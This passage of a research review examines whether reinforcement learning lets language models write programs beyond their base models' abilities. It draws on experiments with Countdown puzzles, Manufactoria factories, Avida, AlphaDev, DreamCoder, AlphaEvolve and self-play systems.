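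In one experiment, models were trained by reinforcement on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers, but every puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C, or a four-number extension of it, was left out. The models still learned to use these patterns. Before reinforcement, they could already write the patterns but very rarely did so for puzzles the patterns would solve. This fits the inheritance view's claim that reinforcement mostly teaches a model *when* to use what it already has, though choosing the right arrangement is most of the skill in Countdown.

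Some arrangements were much easier than others. Models first mastered balanced solutions, in which two numbers combine on each side of the main operation. Solutions with the complicated part on the right were usually the hardest. The classic example is making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, where the answer is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model that writes from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before the part in parentheses that makes it a sensible start.

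When the main operation was division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time with balanced solutions, 77% with the complicated part on the left and 61% with it on the right. The gap was smaller for the largest model, which scored 91%, 83% and 80%. Models trained by imitation learned the patterns in a different order, which suggests that the order comes from reinforcement and not from the puzzle. A small check on formal proofs gave a similar result. A prover trained by reinforcement wrote fewer proofs with the harder part last than its training examples contained.

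Writing code avoids some of this difficulty. A programmer can calculate 8 ÷ 3 first, name the result, subtract it from 3 on the next line and divide at the end. Each line then depends only on what is already written, much as the pigeon's pushing created the scene that prompted it to climb. But the programmer still has to know that 8 ÷ 3 will be useful before there is any sign of it in the program.

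### What helps skills combine

Most of these experiments favour training on combined tasks over drilling the parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while reinforcement on individual skills carries over less well to combinations. This makes sense, because a model must use each skill to solve a combined task, and practising the skills separately doesn't require it to join them. *Composition-RL* (2026) also trains on combined tasks, which it builds from existing problems with checkable answers.

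Ma and Anand found the same asymmetry with worked examples. Training on 250 three-function examples raised success on two-function tasks to 6.0%, while training on 250 two-function examples raised success on three-function tasks to only 2.2%. But the model still needed simpler examples. When trained on three-function examples alone, it solved 0.2% of three-function tasks, compared with 3.2% when trained on a mixture of all three lengths.

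Skills therefore combine best when the learner can first perform each one reliably and is then rewarded for small combinations that it already sometimes gets right. The rewarded tasks should not be solvable with only one of the skills. It also helps a great deal if the skills fit together without a new idea, as gravity and a moving container do.

Programming often meets these conditions, since most functions have clear inputs and outputs and a test can check whether they work together. But in the clearest successes, the task also specified what to combine. Yuan and colleagues wrote out the nesting, and Sun and colleagues described the container and the forces. In Countdown, a model learned to choose a combination itself, but it had only four operations to choose from, and the base model could already write the patterns it needed. A model trained by reinforcement alone found almost nothing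 when it had 119 functions and no description of the method.

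## Does reinforcement yield programs the base model could not write?

After reinforcement, a model usually solves more problems on the first attempt. It may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, which researchers call sharpening, or it may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before. To tell which, researchers give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and compare how many problems each solves at least once. If training only sharpened the model, its lead over the base model should shrink as the number of attempts grows, because the base model will eventually find the same answers.

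### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images. For programming they used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions, and a version of it that had been through reinforcement on 12,000 programming problems with an all-or-nothing reward. They tested both on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems:

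| Attempts at each problem | Solved before reinforcement | Solved after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 28.1% |
| 128 | about 50% | 42.8% |

The base model's score was still climbing steeply at 128 attempts, while the trained model's was levelling off. Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved in one stretch of about 50. Both models solved 19 of them. The base model also solved four that the trained model missed, while the trained model solved only one that the base model missed.

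The mathematics results followed the same pattern. Because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, the researchers read the correct answers to some of the hardest problems. Most of these problems had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. Answers that are correct by luck are much less of a concern in programming.

After training, a model can score lower with 128 attempts even if it can still solve every problem it could solve before. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. Its average score with one attempt rises from 11% to 30%. With 128 attempts, both versions are almost certain to solve the first problem, but the chance of solving the second falls from 92% to 12%, so the average drops from 96% to 56%.

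Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives each token of a text a high probability. Under the base model, a trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more predictable answers. This evidence is fairly weak, partly because it comes from two problems and partly because perplexity averages over all the tokens. For example, replacing five tokens of a 1,000-token answer with tokens that the base model would choose one time in a thousand would raise the perplexity from 1.2 to only about 1.24, but the base model would make all five choices about once in 10^15 attempts.

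Imitation produced a more convincing result. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. A model of that size could therefore learn to solve more problems, but rewarding its own attempts had not taught it to.

Common benchmarks also make it hard to detect new abilities. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, given 1,024 attempts at each. They conclude that the usual training methods mostly sharpen abilities the base model already has, but tests that the base model can almost completely solve couldn't reveal much else. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* revisits the comparison and reports that reinforcement can extend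 what a model can solve.

ProRL, published by Liu, Diao and colleagues in 2025, was an early attempt to train a model past the limits of its base model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the method as combining more training steps with a wide range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference copy. Training penalizes the model for drifting from this copy, so replacing it with a newer one lets the model move further from where it began. Sun and colleagues report that ProRL brought gains on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the base model did poorly. They add that such large and varied collections of tasks make it hard to isolate how reinforcement found a new strategy.

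### A programming language no model had seen

Sun and colleagues, who also ran the bouncing-ball experiment, therefore tried a single kind of task in a new programming language. They based it on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the colours on a strip of tape each robot carries. The player has two kinds of machine. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a route that depends on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end.

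Suppose the tapes contain red and blue symbols, and the factory must accept any tape with a blue somewhere after a red. Two pullers are enough. The first sends the robot back through the same puller if it removes a blue, and on to the second puller if it removes a red. The second sends the robot back through the same puller after a red, and to the exit after a blue. If the tape runs out first, the factory rejects the robot. The language has no variables, so the robot's position is this factory's only record of which symbols have been removed.

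Sun and colleagues chose a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept tapes that contain a longer sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. They wrote 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing, and included a description of the language with each one.

The puzzles and the text version of the language were new, and players' solutions to the original game survived only as images on old websites. The underlying ideas were more familiar, though. Sun and colleagues compare the factories to finite-state automata, simple machines that computer science students learn about early. Recognising a pattern is a standard exercise for such machines, and the model's training data probably included many examples in other notations.

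A Qwen model with four billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. At every training step, it made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles. Training with an all-or-nothing reward did not improve the model, because it has nothing to learn from when all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail.

The researchers then tried partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. Suppose 15 attempts pass four tests out of ten and one passes six. None of the programs works, but the group-relative formula gives the best one an advantage of about +3.87. A complete success among 15 complete failures would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. The model can therefore start learning before it has solved any problem.

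But partial credit rewards improvements just as much when they don't lead towards a correct program. A factory that rejects every robot, for example, passes every test in which rejection is the right answer. In the experiment, the share of tests passed stopped rising after about 100 steps, and the model still almost never wrote a program that passed them all.

Partial credit had nevertheless helped. When Sun and colleagues went back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply. By the end, the model solved nearly all the test puzzles. They call this grokking, a term for when a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training examples.

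The change may have been less sudden than it looks. At a success rate of 0.1%, only slightly more than half of the steps would include a success among their 768 attempts. The rate could rise fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.5%, and still look flat on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

Sun and colleagues also tried to make the jump happen sooner. Putting earlier successful attempts back into the training data worked, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also helped, but this made training less stable, and the model often kept its original wrong solution.

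### Easier puzzles first

Another way to get started was to train the model on easier puzzles, first basic ones and then one of two intermediate families, REGEX or COMPR, which were about equally hard for existing language models. In REGEX, the factory had to recognise a repeating pattern, such as one or more copies of blue-red-blue followed by any number of red pairs. In COMPR, it had to read the tape as a binary number, with blue for 1 and red for 0, and accept it if the number was, for example, at least 27.

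The model went on to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles after training on REGEX, but its success rate stayed low after training on COMPR. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved, since REGEX and HAS both require a factory to detect patterns, while COMPR requires comparing numbers. A trainer who orders tasks only by difficulty may therefore choose the wrong ones. To choose well, the trainer needs some idea of what a solution to the final task will involve, which is close to what somebody must have according to the goal view.

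Partial credit needs less of that knowledge, but it doesn't always work. On a harder family called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a program that passed them all. Partial credit didn't help Ma and Anand's model either, which had to combine functions that change coloured grids. It seems to work only if programs that pass more tests are also closer to a complete solution.

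### What zero in 128 attempts shows

If the base model failed 128 times on each of 100 puzzles, it failed 12,800 times. At 95% confidence, its average success rate was below about 0.023%, or one in 4,300, but not necessarily zero. For any single puzzle, 128 failures show only that the success rate was below about 2.3%.

The true average was probably even lower. At one success in 4,300 attempts, 100 training steps would have produced about 18 successes, yet training with only the all-or-nothing reward made no progress. This isn't conclusive, because so few successes spread over 742 puzzles might not have been enough to learn from.

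Raising a success rate from 0.02% to 99% multiplies the odds of success by about 500,000. Wu and colleagues' formula for selection allows this if β is large enough, but in the actual training, partial credit first led the model to write different wrong programs, and the successful ones developed from those. A program that the base model would have written once in a trillion attempts could have become common this way, although nobody would have found it by sampling from the base model.

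Whether this counts as discovery depends on how rarely the base model wrote correct programs before reinforcement. If it wrote one in every 10,000 attempts, anyone with the tests could have found one by sampling repeatedly, and reinforcement mainly saved time. If it wrote one in a trillion, reinforcement achieved something that repeated sampling could not. The experiment doesn't distinguish these cases. Three million attempts at a few of the puzzles would help, because if all of them failed, the upper limit on the base model's success rate would fall to about one in a million.

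In either case, the result is strong evidence that reinforcement can teach a model to write programs that it previously failed to produce in many attempts. It is weaker evidence against the inheritance view as a whole, because the model may have learned from human text how to recognise patterns and needed reinforcement only to express that knowledge in a new language.

### Tasks with several turns

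Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from models that write one answer and stop, whereas language models that work as agents take several turns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure for agents called PASS@(k,T). It is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may include up to T rounds of interaction, such as searches. When T is zero, it is the ordinary pass@k.

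The second number matters because some tasks can't be done in one round. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent that doesn't already know the answer must first search for the director's name and then search for that person. It couldn't do this with only one search per attempt, however many attempts it made.

Zhai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement on 200 questions that required searching. They then gave it and the base model 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of search:

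| 100 questions of each kind | Solved by base model | Solved after reinforcement | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last kind of question, the two models were about equal with few attempts, and the trained model pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues found the opposite. But the numbers are small. If six questions switch between solved and unsolved purely by chance, a split at least as uneven as five to one will happen about 22% of the time.

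The comparison with imitation is stronger. Another copy of the model learned from worked solutions to the same 200 training questions and solved only 73 of the questions with dependent searches. The reinforced model solved nine questions that this copy missed, while the copy solved only one that the reinforced model missed. If the two were equally likely to solve a question the other missed, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

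Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement enlarged the set of questions the agent could solve. They attribute this to training that made the more successful of the base model's existing range of strategies more frequent. Most of the improvement was in how the agent used what it found, and less was in what it searched for.

Selection can have this effect because improvements at each step multiply over a long task. Suppose a task has five steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete the whole task in about 0.24% of attempts, which gives it a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 60%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises to over 99%. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but it now solves a task it usually failed before. The effect should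 be even greater for large programs, which have far more than five steps.

Some direct evidence comes from programming. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents consistently stay ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grows. This held for three reinforcement algorithms and several models, including an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a multi-turn programming task. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that search for information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in 16. But 16 attempts are too few to show where the base model's limit lies, because in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, some base models overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

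### Problems on which every attempt fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues looked for a way to make such problems useful in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026). They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to see which ones it could solve. Next they chose 10 problems it had solved only after many attempts and 10 it hadn't solved, and trained it to imitate a teacher's worked solutions. Then they trained it with ordinary reinforcement on problems chosen to suit its current level. They repeated the procedure three times.

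On three sets of mathematics problems, this raised the average score at 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models tested, the base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded.

Reinforcement without the teacher changed scores by an average of −0.5 points, but the effect varied widely. On the 2025 AIME problems, it raised one Qwen model's score at 256 attempts from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the model's score with the teacher's help. On MATH-500, it lowered a Llama model's score from 73.6% to 55.4%. A study of only one of these models could have concluded that reinforcement helps or that it hurts, depending on the model.

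The teacher's few solutions contained information that the model's own attempts did not, so the gains over ordinary reinforcement are compatible with the inheritance view and don't show what reward alone can do. In the factory experiment, by contrast, partial credit came from the same tests as the all-or-nothing reward, and nobody showed the model a solution to any HAS puzzle.

### How long to train

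Two other 2026 works found mostly sharpening. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when they sampled 64 answers to each. But it already solved them 23.5% of the time with a single sample and 60% with four, so they could hardly have revealed a new ability.

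In a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", Verma tested the base and trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30 mathematics problems. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 20 and the trained model 19. A one-problem difference is well within chance, as Verma partly acknowledges by calling the result decisive only for that set-up. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, and so never tested whether more training would have changed the outcome.

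More training certainly doesn't help in every case. Yue and colleagues followed a seven-billion-parameter model through 450 steps of reinforcement on 2,000 mathematics problems:

| Steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

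After step 150, the model kept improving on its training problems but hardly improved on new ones, and it solved fewer of the new ones when given 256 attempts at each. It was probably relying more and more on methods that already worked on the training problems.

Du and colleagues got a better result from a longer run. At first, most of their model's apparent progress came from formatting its answers as the grader expected. They then continued training for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have stopped improving, and the share of correct answers, whatever their format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, although they don't show that the base model could never have solved the additional problems.

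The effect of longer training probably depends on whether the tasks keep leading the model to new kinds of success. More steps will make the model more reliable and less varied if it keeps earning rewards for what it already does well, but they give it time to build on new successes if it occasionally solves a problem it used to fail. Sun and colleagues point out that building on such successes is less likely with a large mixed collection of tasks, because the model seldom returns to any one hard problem, and some may need hundreds or thousands of steps. Even in their experiment, which concentrated on a single kind of puzzle, training would have looked like a failure if it had stopped 400 steps after the return to the all-or-nothing reward.

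## Can reward find programs without human examples?

Almost every model discussed so far was trained on human code before receiving any reward. To find out what reward can do by itself, researchers need a learner that has never had access to a human program for its task. Several such learners exist, although most are small, and one of the clearest results comes from evolutionary biology.

### Programs that evolved

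In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied short programs that copy themselves in a simulated world called Avida. Copying errors mutate the programs, which compete for running time. Each population began with 3,600 identical copies of a hand-written, 50-instruction program that could only copy itself.

A program earned more running time, and so copied itself faster, if it calculated a logic function correctly. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Only one of the 26 available instructions, NAND, performed any logic. It outputs a 0 where both strings have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the researchers' shortest hand-written program for it had 19 instructions.

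The reward doubled a program's speed for the simplest functions and multiplied it by 32 for EQU. In some populations, the researchers withheld part of the rewards:

| What earned extra running time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million each on average compared with 12.2 million.

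Where EQU evolved, it depended on 17 to 43 instructions, with a median of 28. But a single mutation usually completed it, because nearly everything else it needed was already in place and serving other functions. In one population that the researchers traced mutation by mutation, EQU needed 35 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions.

In that same population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to calculate NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had that version of the program. Reversing the harmful mutation in the program that first calculated EQU removed its ability to calculate EQU. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation of this kind.

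Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. The complaint is stronger if the experiment is taken as a model of learning to program, because people chose the nine functions and set larger rewards for harder ones. But they didn't need to know the right sequence of steps, since withholding the reward for any one or two of the simpler functions made little difference.

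Selection acts on a population much as reinforcement acts on a policy. If x is the share of the population with a certain program, f the rate at which that program copies itself, and f̄ the average rate, then without mutation its share in the next generation is

x′ = x · f / f̄

Under selection, a program's share of the population changes in proportion to its fitness minus the average fitness (f − f̄), just as a policy-gradient update is proportional to the reward minus a baseline (r − b). If 1% of programs copy themselves twice as fast as the rest, they will make up about 91% of the population after ten generations. However, both selection and reinforcement can only favour programs that already occur.

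A mutation in Avida is a random change to one program's text, whereas a network's next attempt comes from weights that earlier rewards have shaped, including rewards for other tasks. A population has the advantage of holding many programs at once, including slightly worse ones that may lead to better ones, while a single policy tends to concentrate on whatever already works.

The programs in Avida had no description of the task and could not plan. A learner can therefore arrive at a long, exact sequence of instructions without having an abstract goal, although the researchers had one in mind when they set the rewards.

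### Networks that start from random weights

Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, tried something similar with a neural network. The tiny network had two layers of 35 units and started from random weights. It wrote programs in a language of eight commands, which move a pointer along a row of numbers, add or subtract one, read, print and loop. Each program was 100 characters long, so there were about 10^90 possibilities, and the reward came only at the end.

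The researchers graded each output by how close it came to the right one. The score for one test was

S = d(∅, Q\*) − d(Q, Q\*)

where Q is the program's output, Q\* the right output and ∅ an empty list. The distance d adds up the differences between corresponding numbers, and usually adds 256 for each number that is missing or extra. If the right output is 5, 8, then printing nothing scores 0, printing 5 scores 256, printing 5, 9 scores 511 and printing 5, 8 scores 512. A program can therefore earn reward before it passes a single test, which makes this scheme more generous than partial credit for the share of tests passed.

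They compared four methods on 26 tasks, such as reversing a list or adding two numbers. Each method had 25 runs per task and could try up to 20 million programs in each run:

| Method | Average runs out of 25 that passed the original tests | Average runs that also passed new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Genetic algorithm (mutation and recombination) | 8.6 | 4.3 |
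| Priority queue | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The ordinary policy gradient did hardly better than generating programs at random. The priority queue, which worked best, keeps the ten highest-scoring programs found so far and trains the network to imitate them. A rare success therefore keeps influencing the network until ten better programs displace it, whereas the policy gradient uses each attempt only once. This is still reinforcement in a broad sense, since rewarded programs become more probable, but it also retains good programs, as the population in an evolutionary search does.

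One of the network's solutions reverses a list in 11 characters: `,[>,]+[,<.]`. The program reads numbers until the input runs out, then steps backwards and prints each one. The network also learned, without being shown, to erase each number with the *read* command, which works because reading after the end of the input happens to give a zero.

Many other solutions failed outside the original tests. On one task, all 25 runs with the priority queue found a program that passed those tests, but none of the 25 programs passed the new ones. The language was also unusually forgiving. Its interpreter ignored unmatched brackets, so every string of characters would run, whereas most random strings wouldn't run in Python. Abolafia and colleagues say that random search could feasibly find code that earned some reward.

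### Planning each instruction

DeepMind's AlphaDev produced much more useful programs. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) describe training it to write assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out almost directly. They treated this as a game in which each move adds one instruction. After every move, the system ran the program so far on test lists and calculated a reward based on its correctness and speed.

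AlphaDev found programs that sort three numbers in 17 instructions and five numbers in 42, compared with 18 and 46 for the best human versions. Its longest program, for lists of up to five numbers, had 63 instructions, compared with 115 for the human version. Some of the savings came from removing redundant work. For example, once a program has made sure B is no greater than C, it can find the smallest of A, B and C by comparing only A and B. Engineers added AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers to a standard C++ library that programs around the world call constantly.

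AlphaDev examined surprisingly few programs, at most 12 million for any task, while a method that made random edits examined up to 31 trillion. Mankowitz and colleagues had to cover about 10^32 possibilities to prove that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers, and they used shortcuts to rule most of them out quickly.

But AlphaDev also relies on planning. Like AlphaZero, on which it is based, it searches ahead before choosing each instruction. A network picks out promising instructions and estimates how good the finished program will be. The search then explores many continuations, following the better ones further, and favours the instruction it has explored most. Training adjusts the network to rank the search's choice first. So AlphaDev learned from reward how to judge programs, but its engineers built in the planning. They also ruled out some illegal and redundant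 instructions by hand.

AlphaDev therefore counts against the inheritance view, at least for short programs, but it supports the goal view about as much as the reinforcement view. A good example could also replace much of the learning. The random-edit method matched AlphaDev on lists of three, four and five numbers when it started from a nearly optimal sorting program, but it failed to find the best solution for any of them when it started from an empty program.

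### Growing a library

All these learners built every program from the smallest available parts. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that makes larger parts for itself. The system first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. It then looks for code that its solutions share and adds the most useful pieces to a library, where each counts as a single operation. Finally, it generates random programs from the library, works out what tasks they would solve, and trains a network on those tasks to suggest which operations a new task needs. It repeats these three steps using the expanded library and the trained network.

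On tasks involving lists, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list. It used filtering to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and then sorted a list by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five calls to the library, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

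The library matters so much because it can shrink the number of possible programs. With 20 choices at each of 32 steps, there are roughly 4 × 10^41 programs. If the library doubles the choices to 40 but cuts the steps to five, there are only about 100 million.

This is a direct form of skill composition, because a combination that has worked becomes a single action that can be part of a larger combination. Given ten minutes for each new text-editing problem from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

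In its most demanding test, DreamCoder started with recursion and a few basic operations from Lisp, a programming language from the 1950s. It solved 20 introductory exercises in about five days on 64 processors, and it reinvented standard tools of modern programming, such as an operation that applies a function to every item of a list. It had no human solutions to learn from, but people had chosen the exercises, and some were easy enough to solve with the basic operations alone. Those easy exercises gave DreamCoder early successes to build on, as the simpler logic functions did in Avida.

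### Running unfinished code

Ellis, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *Write, Execute, Assess*, built a system that tests a program while writing it, as human programmers usually do. One of its tasks was to write a program that draws a given picture by adding and subtracting simple shapes. After each line, the system runs the unfinished program to produce the drawing so far. A second network, trained on which attempts succeeded, estimates how likely this drawing is to lead to the given picture.

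The system develops many unfinished programs at once and uses the network's estimates of their chances of success to decide which to copy and which to drop. Suppose ten out of 100 programs are on the right track. If the network gives each of those ten a 30% chance of success and each of the others 1%, then copying programs in proportion to their chances raises the share on the right track from 10% to about 77%. The system can repeat this after every line.

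The longest program it wrote had 29 lines and 158 tokens. With about 1.3 million possible lines at each step, there are roughly 10^177 sequences of that length. Similar systems that lacked the estimates or didn't run the code wrote programs of at most 19 lines. The pictures only had to match closely, though, so this is a looser test than sorting numbers correctly.

The reward was all-or-nothing, so the system needed some successes to learn from. It got them by imitating randomly generated programs rather than human-written ones. Because the drawing language has a formal grammar, a computer can generate these programs, run them to see what they draw, and train the network to recover each program from its picture. This works well when random programs resemble the ones people want, but it would help less with a payroll system, since random code almost never does anything like payroll.

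### A pretrained model that proposes the changes

Evolution would go faster if fewer of the mutations were useless. FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023, used a pretrained language model to propose changes to a short function and a separate program to score the results. The best functions went into the prompts for the next round. One function built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line; the largest previously known set had 496. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's main advance as moving from single short functions to codebases of several files.

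Systems like AlphaEvolve discover new programs, but they still depend on human examples. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve relies on its language models' existing knowledge and doesn't train them on the problem. Reward affects only which programs survive. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people also write the instructions, a first version of the code and the program that scores it.

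Successors have mostly tried to make the search more efficient. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several from early 2026, including CodeEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts the ideas behind earlier programs and reuses them along with the code, which made the search up to five times as efficient on 11 mathematical tasks. It isn't clear how much the evolution contributes, since *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that simpler methods do about as well. If so, much of the success comes from the pretrained model, as the inheritance view would predict.

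### Learners that set their own tasks

AlphaZero needed no human games because its opponent improved along with it. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* likewise found that programs in Avida evolved more complex functions when they had to keep up with evolving parasites. Programming has no natural opponent, but one model can take that role by setting problems for another to solve.

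*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model to both propose and solve programming tasks. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the output. As the solver, it must work out one of these three from the other two, and it earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that solve the task, but nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A task that one attempt in four solves earns the proposer 0.75, so the model learns to set hard problems that it can still sometimes solve.

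The "zero" refers to the tasks; the model had already been pretrained on a great deal of human code. Larger models gained more from the training. On Zhao and colleagues' combined coding and mathematics tests, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points. This suggests the method depends on what the model learned in pretraining, although larger networks might also simply learn better from reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) changes how the proposer is rewarded, but also starts from a pretrained Qwen model that specialises in code.

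*ZeroCoder* (2026) has a model learn from tests that it writes itself. The main danger, according to the paper, is that these tests often let wrong programs pass, because models have seen far fewer good tests than good programs. ZeroCoder therefore trains the model to write better tests and better programs together.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, object that a model practising in this closed way can't learn anything beyond the rules of Python and what it already knows, just as someone alone with a Python interpreter could master the language but would never learn what real software contains. In their system, a model removes or reverts code in real codebases, changes the tests to hide the damage, and then tries to repair it. For a valid bug, it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed,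 or −0.8 if all or none do.

This training raised the model's scores on two benchmarks of real software repairs by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points, and it did better than training on human-written bug reports and tests. Nobody told the model what was wrong or how to run the tests, but it had been pretrained, and people had written the codebases. In many of its tasks, the model restored human-written code that it had deleted.

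Newer systems tend to use more human material. *SWE-growth* (November 2026) trains its bug-writing model on real bugs and developers' fixes, and compares the learner with a fixed teacher model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes other systems that use human-written bugs, tests or solutions to keep the practice realistic.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, came much closer to starting from nothing. They trained two networks, each with fewer than 25 million parameters, from random weights. The first writes programs in a language much like the one Abolafia and colleagues used, with ten extra shorthand commands. The second learns to predict the programs' output. They rewarded the first network for programs that would push the second further in the direction it had recently been learning. They had initially considered rewarding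 output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce that by printing random numbers.

The writer soon found programs that print recognisable sequences. One of the simplest is `+[.++]`, which starts at 1, then repeatedly prints the number and adds 2, giving 1, 3, 5, 7. By round 512, the writer had also found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these among 164 million random programs.

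The predictor also got steadily better at predicting English text and Python code, although neither network had trained on human data. It could reverse a string almost perfectly after seeing enough examples of the task. The researchers did use some human text and DNA to choose training settings. Some of what a model gains from pretraining may therefore be general structure that it could learn without human data. This weakens the inheritance view only slightly, because neither network writes programs to meet a given specification, and the predictor learns by prediction instead of reward.

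### Can a goal get in the way?

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study artificial evolution, argued in 2011 that rewarding progress towards an ambitious goal often prevents a learner from reaching it. The steps that lead to a goal may look nothing like it, so a learner rewarded for resemblance to the goal will discard them. The harmful mutation that led to EQU is an extreme example.

In one experiment, researchers evolved simulated robots to find the exit of a maze. When they rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, the robots evolved to drive into a dead end separated from the exit only by a wall. The researchers then ignored the exit and rewarded each robot for finishing far from where others had finished, a method called novelty search. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when rewarding closeness to the exit.

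Searching for novelty worked partly because the maze left so little space to explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall, both methods nearly always failed, because robots could keep finding new places to go outside the maze. Programs can differ in even more useless ways, as the random numbers in Cowsik and colleagues' work show. People also have to decide what counts as different. Comparing robots' final positions helped in the maze, but it's much less obvious how to compare two unfinished programs.

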